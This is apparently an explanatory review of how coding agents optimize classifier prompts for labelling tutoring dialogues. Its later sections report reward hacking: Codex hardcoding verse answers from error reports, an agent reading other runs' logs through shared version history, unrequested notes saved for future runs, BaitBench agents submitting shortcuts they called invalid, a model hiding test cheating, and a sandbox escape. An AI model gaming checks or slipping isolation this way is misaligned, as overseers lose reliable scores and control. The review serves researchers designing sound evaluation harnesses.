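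Yuan and colleagues also tried four optimizers on coder A's labels. Three of them averaged between 71.5% and 73.9% across four questions about self-disclosure. The swapped test, which the team ran with one of the three, suggests that they had mostly learned coder A's interpretation of the codebook, and that their similar scores were not a sign that they had found its true meaning.

This could have happened less with the tutoring labels, because the two coders agreed far more often to begin with. But the agents could still have learned the first author's view of the borderline cases.

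Another, simpler explanation for the convergence is that the agents read the rules in the codebook. Chen and colleagues' published category definitions already restrict Switch and Escalate in this way and count confusion as Engage, though the original codebook lacked the confusion rule. The June version doesn't specify whether the agents in Experiment 2 got the original codebook or an updated one. If they got an updated one, they only had to copy the confusion rule into the prompt, so its appearance in three agents' prompts would not be a discovery.

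A stronger test would give each agent the original codebook and different sessions, labelled by different coders. If the agents still found the same rules, those rules would probably describe the students.

### Experiments 3 and 4: other classifiers

GPT-5.2 and Codex both come from OpenAI, so the team tested whether agents do better with a classifier from their own family. They repeated Experiment 2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the classifier, then with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent again wrote eleven versions from the minimal prompt. The table gives the best overall κ for each pair of agent and classifier and, where the papers report it, the version that reached it.

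| Agent | GPT-5.2 as classifier | Claude Opus 4.5 as classifier | Gemini 3 Pro as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.93 (v7) | 0.93 (v10) | 0.87 |
| Claude Code | 0.91 (v5) | 0.91 (v7) | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 0.93 (v9) | 0.85 | 0.92 (v5) |

The loop worked with all three classifiers, at least on the development set, which matters because a researcher may have to choose a classifier for its price or privacy terms. GPT-5.2 had the highest average, 0.92, against 0.90 for Claude and 0.89 for Gemini. These gaps are only a few labels, and each cell comes from a single run of an agent that would probably write a different prompt if run again.

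The March version concludes that an agent reaches its peak sooner with a classifier from its own model family, but that the peak is no higher. It cites Claude Code as an example, saying it converged faster with Claude, "v7 vs. v5". But Claude Code peaked at v7 with Claude and at v5 with GPT-5.2. It took two versions longer with its own family, which contradicts the claim about speed.

The June version omits Claude Code and keeps the other two examples. Codex peaked earlier with GPT-5.2 (v7) than with Claude (v10), but with Claude it lost time to an edit that broke the format of the classifier's answers, which may have nothing to do with model families. Gemini reached 0.92 at v5 with its own family and 0.93 at v9 with GPT-5.2. A fair comparison would use the version at which Gemini first reached 0.92 with GPT-5.2.

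The results for two agents support the claim, both with complications, and the results for one contradict it. If family made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, at least two out of three would favour the claim half the time. Chen and colleagues now call the finding exploratory but still write that same-family pairs "generally converged faster", which the data don't support. A proper test would involve running each pair several times and counting the versions needed to reach a fixed score, such as 0.90.

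The claim that same-family pairs reach a higher peak is no better supported. The three same-family pairs average 0.92, and the six mixed pairs average 0.90. But if two of the pairs swap partners, so that Codex works with Claude and Claude Code with GPT-5.2, the three pairs still average exactly 0.92.

### Moving a finished prompt to another classifier

In Experiments 3 and 4 the agents wrote new prompts for each classifier. Nobody tried the prompt that Codex had developed with GPT-5.2 on Claude. The March version recommends testing prompts on other models in this way, and most projects will eventually need to, because companies retire old models and a researcher may want to label next year's transcripts with the same prompt.

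Results from other tasks are mixed. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took prompts tuned for chess puzzles on one model and tried them on others. Accuracy rose for 31 of 49 pairs of models, fell for 16 and stayed the same for two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped prompts among 11 models on a harder kind of text classification (deciding whether one passage supports or contradicts another). Most swaps left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, and the average change was −1.4%.

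A labelling prompt may transfer between models better than these do. The rule "Confusion counts as Engage" describes what the human coders meant, so any classifier that can follow instructions should be able to use it. But a sentence that an agent added because GPT-5.2 kept misreading a particular phrase could be useless or misleading to Claude. Most prompts from a loop will contain both kinds of text, and the agent's written reasons can help a researcher tell them apart.

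The check takes only one pass over the gold-labelled sessions. The new classifier labels them with the old prompt, and the researcher compares κ on each dimension and counts how many individual labels changed. If κ has dropped, a few more passes of the loop with the new classifier may raise it again.

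## How agents misunderstand the labelling task

A coding agent can see a real pattern in the classifier's errors and still write the wrong rule for it. Chen and colleagues describe three edits that sharply lowered κ and one that raised it, a rule that confusion counts as engagement. It is harder to tell what that gain means.

### A keyword in place of a meaning

Early in Experiment 1, Claude Code found that GPT-5.2 was wrongly labelling "prove this" requests as Answer-Seeking, so it added a rule that requests containing "prove" or "show that" indicate Help-Seeking, because "proofs require understanding, not just answers". GPT-5.2 then labelled "prove 2+2=4 for me" as Help-Seeking, although a student who wrote that would plainly want the chatbot to do the work. Overall κ fell from 0.77 to 0.71, and the team reverted the change.

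The reason given for the rule is that writing a proof takes understanding, but a student can ask someone else to write one without wanting to understand it. About 35% of all sessions in this course concerned proof techniques, which would be 28 of the 80 labelled sessions if the sample had the same mix. Homework problems often begin with "Prove that", so a student who pastes one into the chat uses the word "prove" whether they want a hint or a finished solution.

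The drop in κ for student intent was probably larger than the drop in the overall score. If the overall score in Experiment 1 is a plain average of the three dimensions, and the edit affected only student intent, κ for intent must have fallen by 0.18.

The team concluded that keyword rules can have unintended consequences, but more were added to the prompt. One of the next edits associated "what" with Procedural questions and "why" with Conceptual ones, and told the classifier to go by the final sentence when a student asked both. Taken literally, the rule for "what" is also wrong, because "What is an equivalence relation?" asks for a definition, which the codebook counts as Conceptual. Yet Chen and colleagues credit this phase's edits with raising κ for topic type from 0.64 to 0.77. A later edit made "I don't know, can you just explain it?" count as Escalate because of the word "just", although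 a student who asks for an explanation may well be trying to understand.

Trigger words are tempting because they often appear with the right category in a small sample. A rise in κ on the same 80 sessions can't show whether a word indicates the category or just happened to appear with it.

### A catch-all category moved to the front

In Experiment 4, Codex edited a prompt for Gemini 3 Pro. Earlier versions ranked the intent categories in the order Answer-Seeking, Help-Seeking, Other. In v3, Codex moved Other to the front and added extensive rules for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Gemini 3 Pro then began to label students who genuinely wanted help as Other, and κ fell from 0.85 to 0.78. If the team pooled the labels, as seems likely, that is about 13 more wrong labels out of 240. Codex noticed the drop and partly restored the old prompt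 in v4, and κ returned to 0.85.

Chen and colleagues don't describe the errors that led to this edit. Presumably the classifier had miscategorised a few students who tried to get round the chatbot's refusal to give answers. But most such students already fall under the codebook's Answer-Seeking category, which includes attempts to extract solutions through indirect questioning.

The order of the categories matters because a session often fits more than one and is assigned to the one with the highest priority. Other includes ambiguous conversations, and much of what students type to a tutor is at least slightly ambiguous. If Other comes first instead of last, it can include any session with an odd or unclear message, even if the student obviously wants help, rather than only the sessions that fit neither of the main categories. The long passage on jailbreaks may have made this worse by suggesting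 that jailbreaks were common.

An agent can improve the description of a rare category without giving it priority over the common ones.

### A shorter prompt that broke the output

The largest drop in κ came from inconsistent output formatting, not from the meaning of the labels. In Experiment 3, Codex was editing a prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, and at v7 it cut the text heavily to reduce token costs. In the instruction that Chen and colleagues quote, Codex was told to maximize κ, with no mention of cost. Without the deleted text, Claude's answers varied in format, and the script could read the labels for only 7 of the 80 sessions. κ fell from 0.86 to 0.60. Codex restored the critical sections at v8, and κ rose to 0.84.

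Even in v6, the version before the cut, the script could read only 39 of the 80 sessions, yet κ was 0.86. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they scored the other 41, but they can't have counted them all as errors. Plain agreement would then have been at most 49%, and κ is never higher than plain agreement. The script must have skipped the unreadable sessions or given them a default label.

If the unreadable sessions were skipped, the 0.86 was computed on about half the data and the 0.60 on seven sessions. The 39 readable sessions may also have been easier than the rest, for example if Claude tended to add commentary to its answer when a session was long or hard to classify. The later peak of 0.93 for this pair of agent and classifier has the same problem, because the papers don't report how many sessions were readable.

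Counting every unreadable answer as wrong would have fixed the score. κ at v6 would have been below 0.5, giving the agent a strong reason to repair the format one version earlier. Many model providers also let researchers restrict a classifier's output to a fixed set of labels, which prevents most failures of this kind.

### Does confusion count as engagement?

At v8 of Experiment 1, Claude Code added the rule that confusion counts as Engage. Chen and colleagues consider this their most significant insight because they think the agent found a criterion that the coders had applied but not written down. They connect the rule to productive failure, Kapur's theory that struggling with a problem can teach more than direct instruction.

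A less striking explanation is that the agent recovered a convention that the team had worked out in discussion and then left out of the prompt. The coders' long discussions of confusion during training support this explanation, as does the printed definition of Engage, which includes confused students. The first author's notes on the resolved disagreements may already have contained the rule.

This second account fits the evidence better. The rule is hard to call tacit knowledge if the coders had argued about it before they started. The codebook may well have lacked the rule even so, since people can discuss a distinction at length and forget to write it down, and the printed definition could be a later revision. The edit was useful either way, but a dated copy of the codebook and notes from the two calibration meetings would settle the question.

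Neither account shows that confused students are engaged, because a rule that reproduces the coders' convention raises κ even if the convention is wrong. If the coders had treated "I don't know" as giving up, the agent would have found the opposite pattern, written the opposite rule and seen a similar gain, and it could have found a theory to support that rule too.

The convention could realistically be wrong, because the chatbot answers with hints and "I don't know" may be the easiest way to get another one. A student who types it five times in a row, until the hints add up to a solution, hasn't demanded an answer and would count as Engage. Researchers who study tutoring software call this behaviour "gaming the system". Chen and colleagues note that the same phrase can signal productive confusion in one exchange and frustration in another.

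To test the convention of counting confusion as engagement, researchers need evidence from outside the labels. They could check whether students who say they are confused later write steps of their own, or whether they do better on the next problem than students who demand answers. Until then, a team can label confused students separately within Engage. Otherwise a finding that most students engage with the tutor might largely reflect that convention.

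### How exceptions accumulate

The published instructions in Experiment 2 told each agent to analyse the category with the lowest κ, identify patterns in the disagreements, and improve the prompt. These instructions direct the agent's attention to the sessions the classifier gets wrong, but a new rule in the prompt also applies to the sessions the classifier gets right.

Suppose the classifier labels 70 of 80 sessions correctly, and the agent reads the other 10 and writes a rule that fixes four of them. If the rule also changes five of the 70 correct labels, the score falls, even though every session the agent read seemed to support the rule. This problem grows as the prompt improves, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct labels to break. It probably contributed to the decline in Codex's score after v7.

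In *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization*, Koh, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini answer questions using several retrieved paragraphs. A second model read some of the results and wrote one edit to the prompt. The team then counted how many of 500 held-out answers each edit fixed and how many it broke.

| What the second model read | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy (51.4% before the edit) |
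|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 35 | 19 | 54.6% |
| Failures and successes, chosen at random | 52 | 14 | 59.0% |
| Failures and similar successes | 54 | 9 | 60.4% |

Most of the benefit came from including any successes, rather than from choosing similar ones. The best edit told the model to return only the exact short answer. Koh and colleagues then tried another edit to fix answers that had become too imprecise because they left out a qualifier. They rejected it because it fixed 7 answers on the validation questions and broke 36. The two edits conflict, since the first is meant to shorten answers and the second to lengthen them. In the tutoring loop, the researcher approves an edit before seeing its score, so the second edit could have entered the prompt.

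However, showing successes doesn't always help. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing examples and candidate prompts for a small model that rewrote its own prompt. The average gain over five tasks was largest when the model was shown only failures, at 8.0 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for a balanced mix of failures and successes. Most of the 8.0-point gain came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On graduate-level science questions, the failures-only prompt lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, and 19.6% of the answers that had been right became wrong. The balanced mix reduced that share to 16.5%, but on the mathematics problems it made 25.0% of the right answers wrong, compared with 7.5% for failures only.

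Neither study involved sorting text into a fixed set of categories. In that task, edits may be more likely to make correct labels wrong, because widening one category always takes items from another. Showing the agent some correctly labelled sessions from both sides of a boundary takes little effort, but the researcher should still count how many correct labels each edit makes wrong.

Over many cycles, rules written for particular errors can fill a prompt. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, give an example from a counting task. "List each item in the input one by one" helps with any input, whereas a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables helps only when the input mentions tomatoes. They describe a prompt's inefficiency as

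length in tokens × (1 − average scope)

where a rule's scope runs from 0 to 1 according to how widely it applies. A 40-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 scores 4, and a 350-token prompt with an average scope of 0.4 scores 210. Nobody can measure scope directly, so the formula is mainly a way of thinking about the problem. In practice, TextReg has a language model sort each proposed correction into general rules, patches for a single case, and changes of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also records which rules recur, since a correction that several different errors suggest is more likely to be general.

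Fu and colleagues optimized prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on harder versions with seven. They compared their method with TextGrad, which rewrites a prompt based on a model's written criticism.

| | Prompt length after 12 steps | Accuracy on harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 41 tokens | 42.0% |
| TextGrad | 351 tokens | 39.8% |
| REVOLVE (also considers how answers change over time) | 131 tokens | 43.9% |
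| TextReg | 160 tokens | 47.0% |

TextGrad's final prompt was more than eight times as long as its starting prompt and performed slightly worse. But length alone doesn't explain the results, because REVOLVE's prompt was shorter than TextReg's and still did worse. TextGrad's accuracy also stayed between 42% and 43% for most of the run and fell only near the end.

On new puzzles with three objects, TextGrad scored higher than TextReg, by 92.2% to 91.5% on one kind and 89.8% to 86.0% on the other. Narrow rules can therefore help on data that resembles the development set and hurt when the data changes. A tutoring prompt might do well on held-out sessions from the same two semesters but fail on another course. The puzzles and the small models that solved them are very different from student dialogues and GPT-5.2, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

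*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) includes an optimized prompt for answering questions from supplied paragraphs. It warns the model not to get stuck on "detailed railroad or geographic descriptions". Railroads have nothing to do with the task, so the warning presumably came from one or two training examples. In the same prompt, "the single most important rule" is never to return an empty response. That rule may have fixed a technical fault, but it doesn't help the model find the right answer.

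### Do agents find the true cause of an error?

Reading more examples won't help if the agent misjudges why the classifier went wrong. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, tested this by asking GPT-4 to explain invented errors and improve the prompt. They created the errors by altering another model's answers to the training questions, so the errors no longer reflected what that model had got wrong. On three of four tasks, the resulting prompts did about as well as prompts based on real errors.

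GPT-4's explanations were also much the same in both cases. On a counting task, it often complained that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one, sometimes when the prompt already covered this. From the second step on, more than half of its complaints about a prompt repeated earlier ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was making educated guesses from what it already knew about such tasks. Some of the guesses did improve the prompts.

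GPT-4 is now an old model, but a later experiment suggests the same thing. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve prompts for three reasoning tests while showing it deliberately wrong answer keys. In the main comparisons, accuracy was not significantly lower than with the correct keys. In a smaller exploratory test, accuracy on one task fell when they also used wrong answers to choose between prompts. They think optimization mostly helps with format and general advice, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely uses an insight from a particular question.

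A model can do arithmetic without an answer key, but it can't know a coder's labelling conventions without seeing the labels. Yuan and colleagues' prompts for companion conversations changed greatly depending on which coder's labels they used. The confusion rule also came from the labels. The more likely danger is that the agent finds a real pattern and explains it with a plausible guess. That seems to have happened with "prove". GPT-5.2 was mislabelling those requests, but the explanation came from a general belief about proofs.

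Agents can't learn from some errors because the fault lies in the test. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 74 tasks chosen because agents often failed them. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, and the agent was also confirmed to be at fault in only 35. Because of how the tasks were chosen, these proportions don't apply to the benchmark as a whole.

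The tutoring data has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues sorted the remaining disagreements into four groups:

| Type of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Intent was ambiguous, and the human coders had also disagreed | 38% |
| A phrase's meaning depended on earlier exchanges | 27% |
| The student's intent changed during the session | 22% |
| The interaction was unusual and appeared only once or twice | 13% |

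No single label is correct for a student who starts by working and ends by demanding the answer, whatever the wording. An agent told to maximize κ may still write a rule for that session, and the rule will mostly reflect how the coders happened to label it.

Two recent methods try to diagnose failures better before anyone writes a rule. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) runs the model several times on the same problems, sorts the failures into error categories, and then writes guidance for those categories. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns agents that run whole research projects, has the agent propose three to five possible causes, each with evidence from the failure. A separate step then ranks the causes, because a model that scores its own explanations tends to endorse them.

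An agent working this way might have considered three causes for the "prove" errors. GPT-5.2 could have taken any command as a demand for an answer, mistaken pasted homework text for the student's own words, or judged the first message without looking at how the student responded to hints. These explanations lead to different predictions. If pasted text were the cause, for example, removing the homework problem from the transcript should make most of the errors disappear. The agent could check this on a handful of sessions before changing the prompt.

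### Warning signs

A researcher can check for most of these faults with a few searches and counts:

- Long lists of exceptions. Ask the agent how many development sessions each rule applies to, and how many labels change when it removes the rule. A rule that affects only one session is close to a memorised answer and should usually go.
- Trigger words. If a rule depends on a word such as "prove" or "just", search for the word in the unlabelled sessions and read twenty of them. If students use it with different intentions, rewrite the rule to describe the intention.
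- Falling parse rates. Print the number of readable answers beside κ for every version, and count unreadable ones as wrong. Do this after additions as well as cuts, since Ma and colleagues found that new guidance also increased format errors.
- Gains in one category at the expense of another. List every label that changed since the last version, on all dimensions, and mark each as fixed or broken. Then read the fixed ones too. Chen and colleagues found that some edits improved a subset of cases by blurring distinctions that mattered to the theory, and κ alone would not have revealed this.

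## How agents raise the score without labelling better

The edits that lowered κ in the tutoring study were mistakes about what the categories mean. An agent can also raise a score by taking a shortcut that avoids the intended task. Researchers often call the deliberate use of shortcuts reward hacking. The simplest shortcut is to store the correct answers to the scored items.

### An agent that memorised its test

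Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues describe such a case in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*. They run a Telegram bot that helps people memorise the Quran. A user recites, a speech-recognition system transcribes the recording, and a program identifies the verses and splits the transcript by verse. The program should reject recordings that aren't recitations. The transcripts are noisy, and people repeat themselves, restart and skip verses. The team had 258 recordings with correct answers, four of which were not recitations.

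The score is the sum of three error rates, so lower is better: one for identifying the verses, one for assigning words to them, and one for rejecting recordings that aren't recitations. Both agents, Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5), started from a program that rejects everything, which scores 2.0. Each agent had three runs of at most 30 experiments or one hour, and could stop a run earlier if the score levelled off.

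| Run | Final score | Experiments | Lines of code | Hardcoded verse numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.0875 | 13 | 202 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.0852 | 12 | 292 | 0 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.0621 | 13 | 341 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0061 | 30 | 456 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0101 | 16 | 387 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0050 | 22 | 486 | 41 |

Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078 (lower is better), but Codex made its later gains largely by writing the answers to individual recordings into its program. All six runs arrived at the same basic algorithm, which standardises the spelling, looks for short word sequences that match the Quran, and aligns the rest of the transcript around them. After 13 experiments, about where Claude Code stopped, Codex had reached only 0.026 to 0.044. One program contained a garbled transcript paired with the number of the verse it came from, which doesn't help when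 the same verse is garbled differently.

The last column of the table shows how many different six-digit strings each final program contained. The team counted these because every verse number in this dataset has six digits, and counting them required no judgement. The count could include a few legitimate constants, but Claude Code's programs contained no six-digit strings.

Two of the Codex runs scored better than the human answer key, which scored about 0.008 because its answers for two recordings were internally inconsistent. A score better than the answer key's is a good reason to stop a run and look for a fault in the test.

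Codex could memorise answers because, after each experiment, the scoring script listed the recordings that the program had got wrong, along with the expected verse numbers. The script also computed the score on these same recordings, so every memorised answer counted as an improvement.

None of the instructions forbade memorising answers. They asked the agents to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions, but that rule didn't apply because a program with memorised answers scores better than one without them. Claude Code read the same reports, refused to write special cases for single recordings, and called the remaining failures "structurally unwinnable".

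### A second study with held-out recordings

Askarbekuly and colleagues then changed four things:

- They divided the recordings into 151 for development and 107 held out, and scored the final programs on the held-out ones themselves.
- They removed the expected answers from the error report.
- They told both agents that a held-out set existed and that memorised answers would not carry over to it.
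- They ran each agent in a fresh copy of the project, without access to other runs.

They expected that Codex's programs would not transfer well to new recordings.

| Run | Development score | Held-out score | Held-out score without rejection errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
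| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

The hardcoded verse numbers disappeared, and the result was the opposite of what the team expected. On identifying and splitting verses in held-out recordings, Claude Code did worse, averaging 0.121 to Codex's 0.085. The two agents' best runs scored almost the same, so the difference comes from Claude Code's two weaker runs. With only three runs per agent, another three could change the order.

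Codex did worse on the full score, averaging 0.251, because one of its programs accepted a recording that wasn't a recitation. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to that program's score. It also accounts for most of the evidence that Codex overfitted more. Codex's score worsened by an average of 0.231 between development and held-out recordings, compared with 0.052 for Claude Code. Without that recording, the figure for Codex is about 0.064.

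Because four things changed at once, nobody can tell which of them stopped the memorising. Askarbekuly and colleagues write in their conclusion that it vanished "with one paragraph of disclosure", but in their discussion they attribute this to the four changes together and call for an experiment that varies only the disclosure. The held-out recordings can't have changed the agents' behaviour by themselves, because the agents never saw a score on them and wouldn't have known about them without the disclosure. Removing the answers from the report probably helped by making memorising harder, but an agent with access to the project's files could probably still have found the answers for the development recordings, because the scoring script needed them.

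A collaborator later ran two other agents, Cursor and Antigravity, in the second harness, and neither memorised recordings. But nobody had run them in the first harness, so they might not have memorised recordings there either.

*EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where they could hardcode the test answers or edit the test files. Both Codex and Claude Code exploited this, so cheating is not unique to Codex.

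The agents made real progress despite memorising. The best program from the second study, written by Codex, has replaced the one the team had spent months building by hand for the bot. The old program's error on the held-out recordings was 0.760, and the new one's was 0.079. Most of that difference again comes from a single rejection that the old program missed. Without it, the old program's error was 0.26, about three times the new one's. The team chose the new program by its held-out score, so its true advantage may be slightly smaller.

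### Agents as finders of label errors

Working separately, both agents flagged the same development recording as probably mislabelled because the number of verses in the human answer looked wrong. Neither tried to fit that answer. The team checked the recording after both studies and corrected the label. Nobody had asked the agents to audit the data; they reported the problem while explaining which failures they considered unfixable.

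A researcher with a labelling project can ask for such a list directly, but the results are harder to check. A reviewer can check a recitation against the text of the Quran, but has to judge whether a student was asking for help or for the answer. If coders reconsider only the sessions where the classifier disagreed with them, every correction moves the labels towards the classifier's, so κ rises even if the new labels are no better than the old ones. It is safer to mix the flagged sessions with some that nobody flagged, and to have the coders relabel them all without seeing the classifier's answers or the agent's argument.

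### Five rules for the harness

Askarbekuly and colleagues draw five rules from the things that went wrong:

1. Hold out data, score the final program on it yourself, and report the gap. In the first study, the score couldn't distinguish a better algorithm from a longer list of memorised answers.
2. Keep the correct answers out of error reports. Codex had memorised exactly the verse numbers that the report printed.
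3. Isolate each run through the set-up of the project, rather than by instruction. One Codex run used the project's shared version history to read the logs of the first study and the unfinished solution of a Claude Code run. The team discarded the run and repeated it.
4. Check the agent's own memory and settings. Claude Code twice saved unrequested notes for "future runs on this repo". They had no effect, but only because the team never used the same folder twice.
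5. Report the parts of a score separately, and write down predictions beforehand. One missed rejection decided the overall comparison on held-out recordings, and the team's prediction about Codex turned out to be wrong.

Agents can also receive answers through routes other than error reports. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) studies agents that extract figures from technical datasheets. Late in the project, a code review found that the harness was sending the agent the correct value, the passage containing it and the margin of error allowed in scoring. The descriptions of most items also revealed the number. The team fixed this by listing the few fields the agent could see, rather than trying to list every field to hide, and reran the experiments.

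A fresh folder may not be enough for the third rule. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Anthropic's model Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but held-out labels are safest on a machine the agent can't reach.

The second rule is hard to follow when improving a labelling prompt. Codex could work out the right verse from the Quran itself, but an agent can learn coders' conventions only from their labels. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues were therefore as exposed to the correct answers as Codex was in the first Quran study. A workable compromise is to let the agent read errors on one set of labelled items and have a script accept a change only if it improves the score on another set, as Schäfer did with scientific preprints. Memorising answers from the first set then doesn't help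 a change get accepted.

### BaitBench and shortcuts in the data

The loophole in the Quran harness was an accident. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts on purpose to measure how often agents use them. They gave agents tables of artificial data with 50 numerical columns and asked for a program that predicts one more column, the target. The agents worked in a loop modelled on Karpathy's, with a training set and a public test set. Prasad and colleagues then scored the final program on a held-out set that lacked the shortcut. There were three kinds of task:

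- Recurring entities. Each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and each entity has its own fixed offset in the target. The same entities appear in the training and public test sets, so a program can look up an entity's average. The held-out entities are all new.
- Near-duplicates. Each public test row has four near-copies in the training set with exactly the same target. The held-out rows have none.
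- No signal. The target is a coin flip, so no program can really predict it. Accuracy above 50% on the public test comes from luck or from fitting the public answers.

In the first task, the target for a row with columns x from entity e is

y = β·x + b_e + noise

where β is a fixed set of weights and b_e is the entity's offset. The columns account for about 40% of the target's variance, the offset for 40% and the noise for 20%. A program that uses only the columns leaves 60% unexplained, so its typical error is √0.6, or about 0.77 standard deviations of the target. Averaging the entity's four training rows captures the offset as well and leaves only noise, for an error of about √(0.2 + 0.2/4) = 0.5. But a new entity has no earlier rows to average. A program that can only guess the overall mean for such entities has an error of 1.

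The public-to-held-out gap is the difference between the public and held-out scores. In this example, it rises from 0 to 0.5 if the agent replaces a program that uses the columns with one that uses only the entity averages. Prasad and colleagues had two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge 1,258 runs from these scores and the agent's code and actions. On the two tasks with real signal, the median gap was 1.005 in runs the judges called reward hacking and 0.012 in the others. Because the judges had seen the gaps, the difference in medians shows that they applied their criterion consistently, but it is not independent evidence that they were right.

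The judges called 57.1% of runs reward hacking. In half of the runs, the prompt included a validity rule against using such shortcuts.

| Model | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
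| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The Claude models had the highest rates here, although Claude Code memorised nothing in the Quran study. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did log some, its rate was 46.8%.

The rate depended more on the kind of task than on the rule. It was 82.5% with recurring entities, 72.5% with near-duplicates and 16.3% with no signal. On the no-signal task, the agents still often broke their instructions by reading the public test answers to choose between models, but the judges counted this only if the final program depended on it. The two judges also agreed least on this task, putting the rate at 11.7% and 21.0%.

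An agent can also get a misleading score on the no-signal task without reading any answers. The task's smallest version has only 20 rows in its public test. A program that guesses at random has a 13% chance of getting at least 13 right (65%), so an agent that tries ten unrelated programs has about a 76% chance of finding one that does. Choosing the best of many prompt versions on a small development set inflates κ in the same way.

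All seven models now have stronger successors, and the rates may have changed. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a still later model, has a section on the model's reasoning about how it will be graded.

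### When is it cheating to use the past?

A competent analyst predicting how much each of a shop's regular customers will spend next month would start with what that customer has spent before. This method fails only if the shop wants predictions for new customers. The basic BaitBench prompt did not specify whether the program was for predicting known entities or new ones. Its instruction was to "get the lowest rmse" (a measure of prediction error), and the agent had a column that identifies the entities. The sample experiment log in the prompt lists "try target mean by group" as an ordinary thing to try. If the same entities recur in future data, the program should use their averages.

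The judges' instructions were also broad enough to cover any program that did much better on the public test than on held-out data in the way the shortcut would predict, even if the code was clean. Rows from the same entity have nearly identical values in all 50 columns, so a standard flexible model can learn the offsets without using the entity column. An agent could fit such a model in good faith and still count as a reward hacker. Both judges flagged 681 runs, and in 272 of them neither judge classified the exploit as directly visible in the code.

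A program could use the average for entities in its training data and the 50 columns for new ones. It would predict new entities as well as a program that uses only the columns, and familiar entities much better. It would still show a gap, of about 0.27 in the example above, but its users would be no worse off.

Hacking is harder to excuse in the runs with the validity rule, because the rule made the program's purpose clear. Agents in these runs were instructed not to keep any gain that depended on duplication or entity overlap, and were asked to report both. Yet the hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the fall. Of 552 matched pairs of runs, 55 had hacking only in the run without the rule, and 27 only in the run with it.

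Prasad and colleagues also had a language model read what the agents wrote about the 681 flagged runs. In 59.3% of them, the agent named the shortcut or questioned its validity. Most of these agents presented the shortcut as a successful method, as an agent would if it thought the shortcut was legitimate. In 113 runs (16.6%), the agent called the method invalid or questionable and submitted it anyway. These runs are the best evidence of knowing misuse. Among the runs that judges flagged both with and without the rule, the rule raised the share with such admissions from 9.7% to 26.5%, so it often changed what the agent wrote about the shortcut without changing the program.

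Asking agents to reflect more did not help. In a smaller test, agents had to mark every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure and explain why. Among runs in which the agent logged an experiment, the judge flagged 56.3% of those with this extra step and 55.6% of those without it.

The 57.1% is therefore a good measure of how often programs relied on patterns that vanished in the held-out data, but it overstates how often agents knowingly cheated. Both are problems for someone setting up a loop, and an agent that has been told what the new data will look like has less excuse for relying on those patterns. Telling it "The prompt must work for next year's students, on different homework problems" is more useful than telling it "do not overfit".

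The held-out data should match that description. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) put all questions based on the same article on the same side of the split, so the test contained only new topics. The Quran team split its data by recording, and its 151 development recordings came from only nine people, so the held-out recordings probably include some of the same voices. That is a reasonable test for a bot with regular users, but it is a weak test of how well the program handles new ones.

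### Answers copied into a prompt

A labelling prompt can hold fewer memorised answers than a program can, but a few lines are enough to affect κ on 80 sessions. For example, the rule "If the student asks about seating people at a round table and then writes 'whatever', answer Switch" might correct the label for one session and never apply again.

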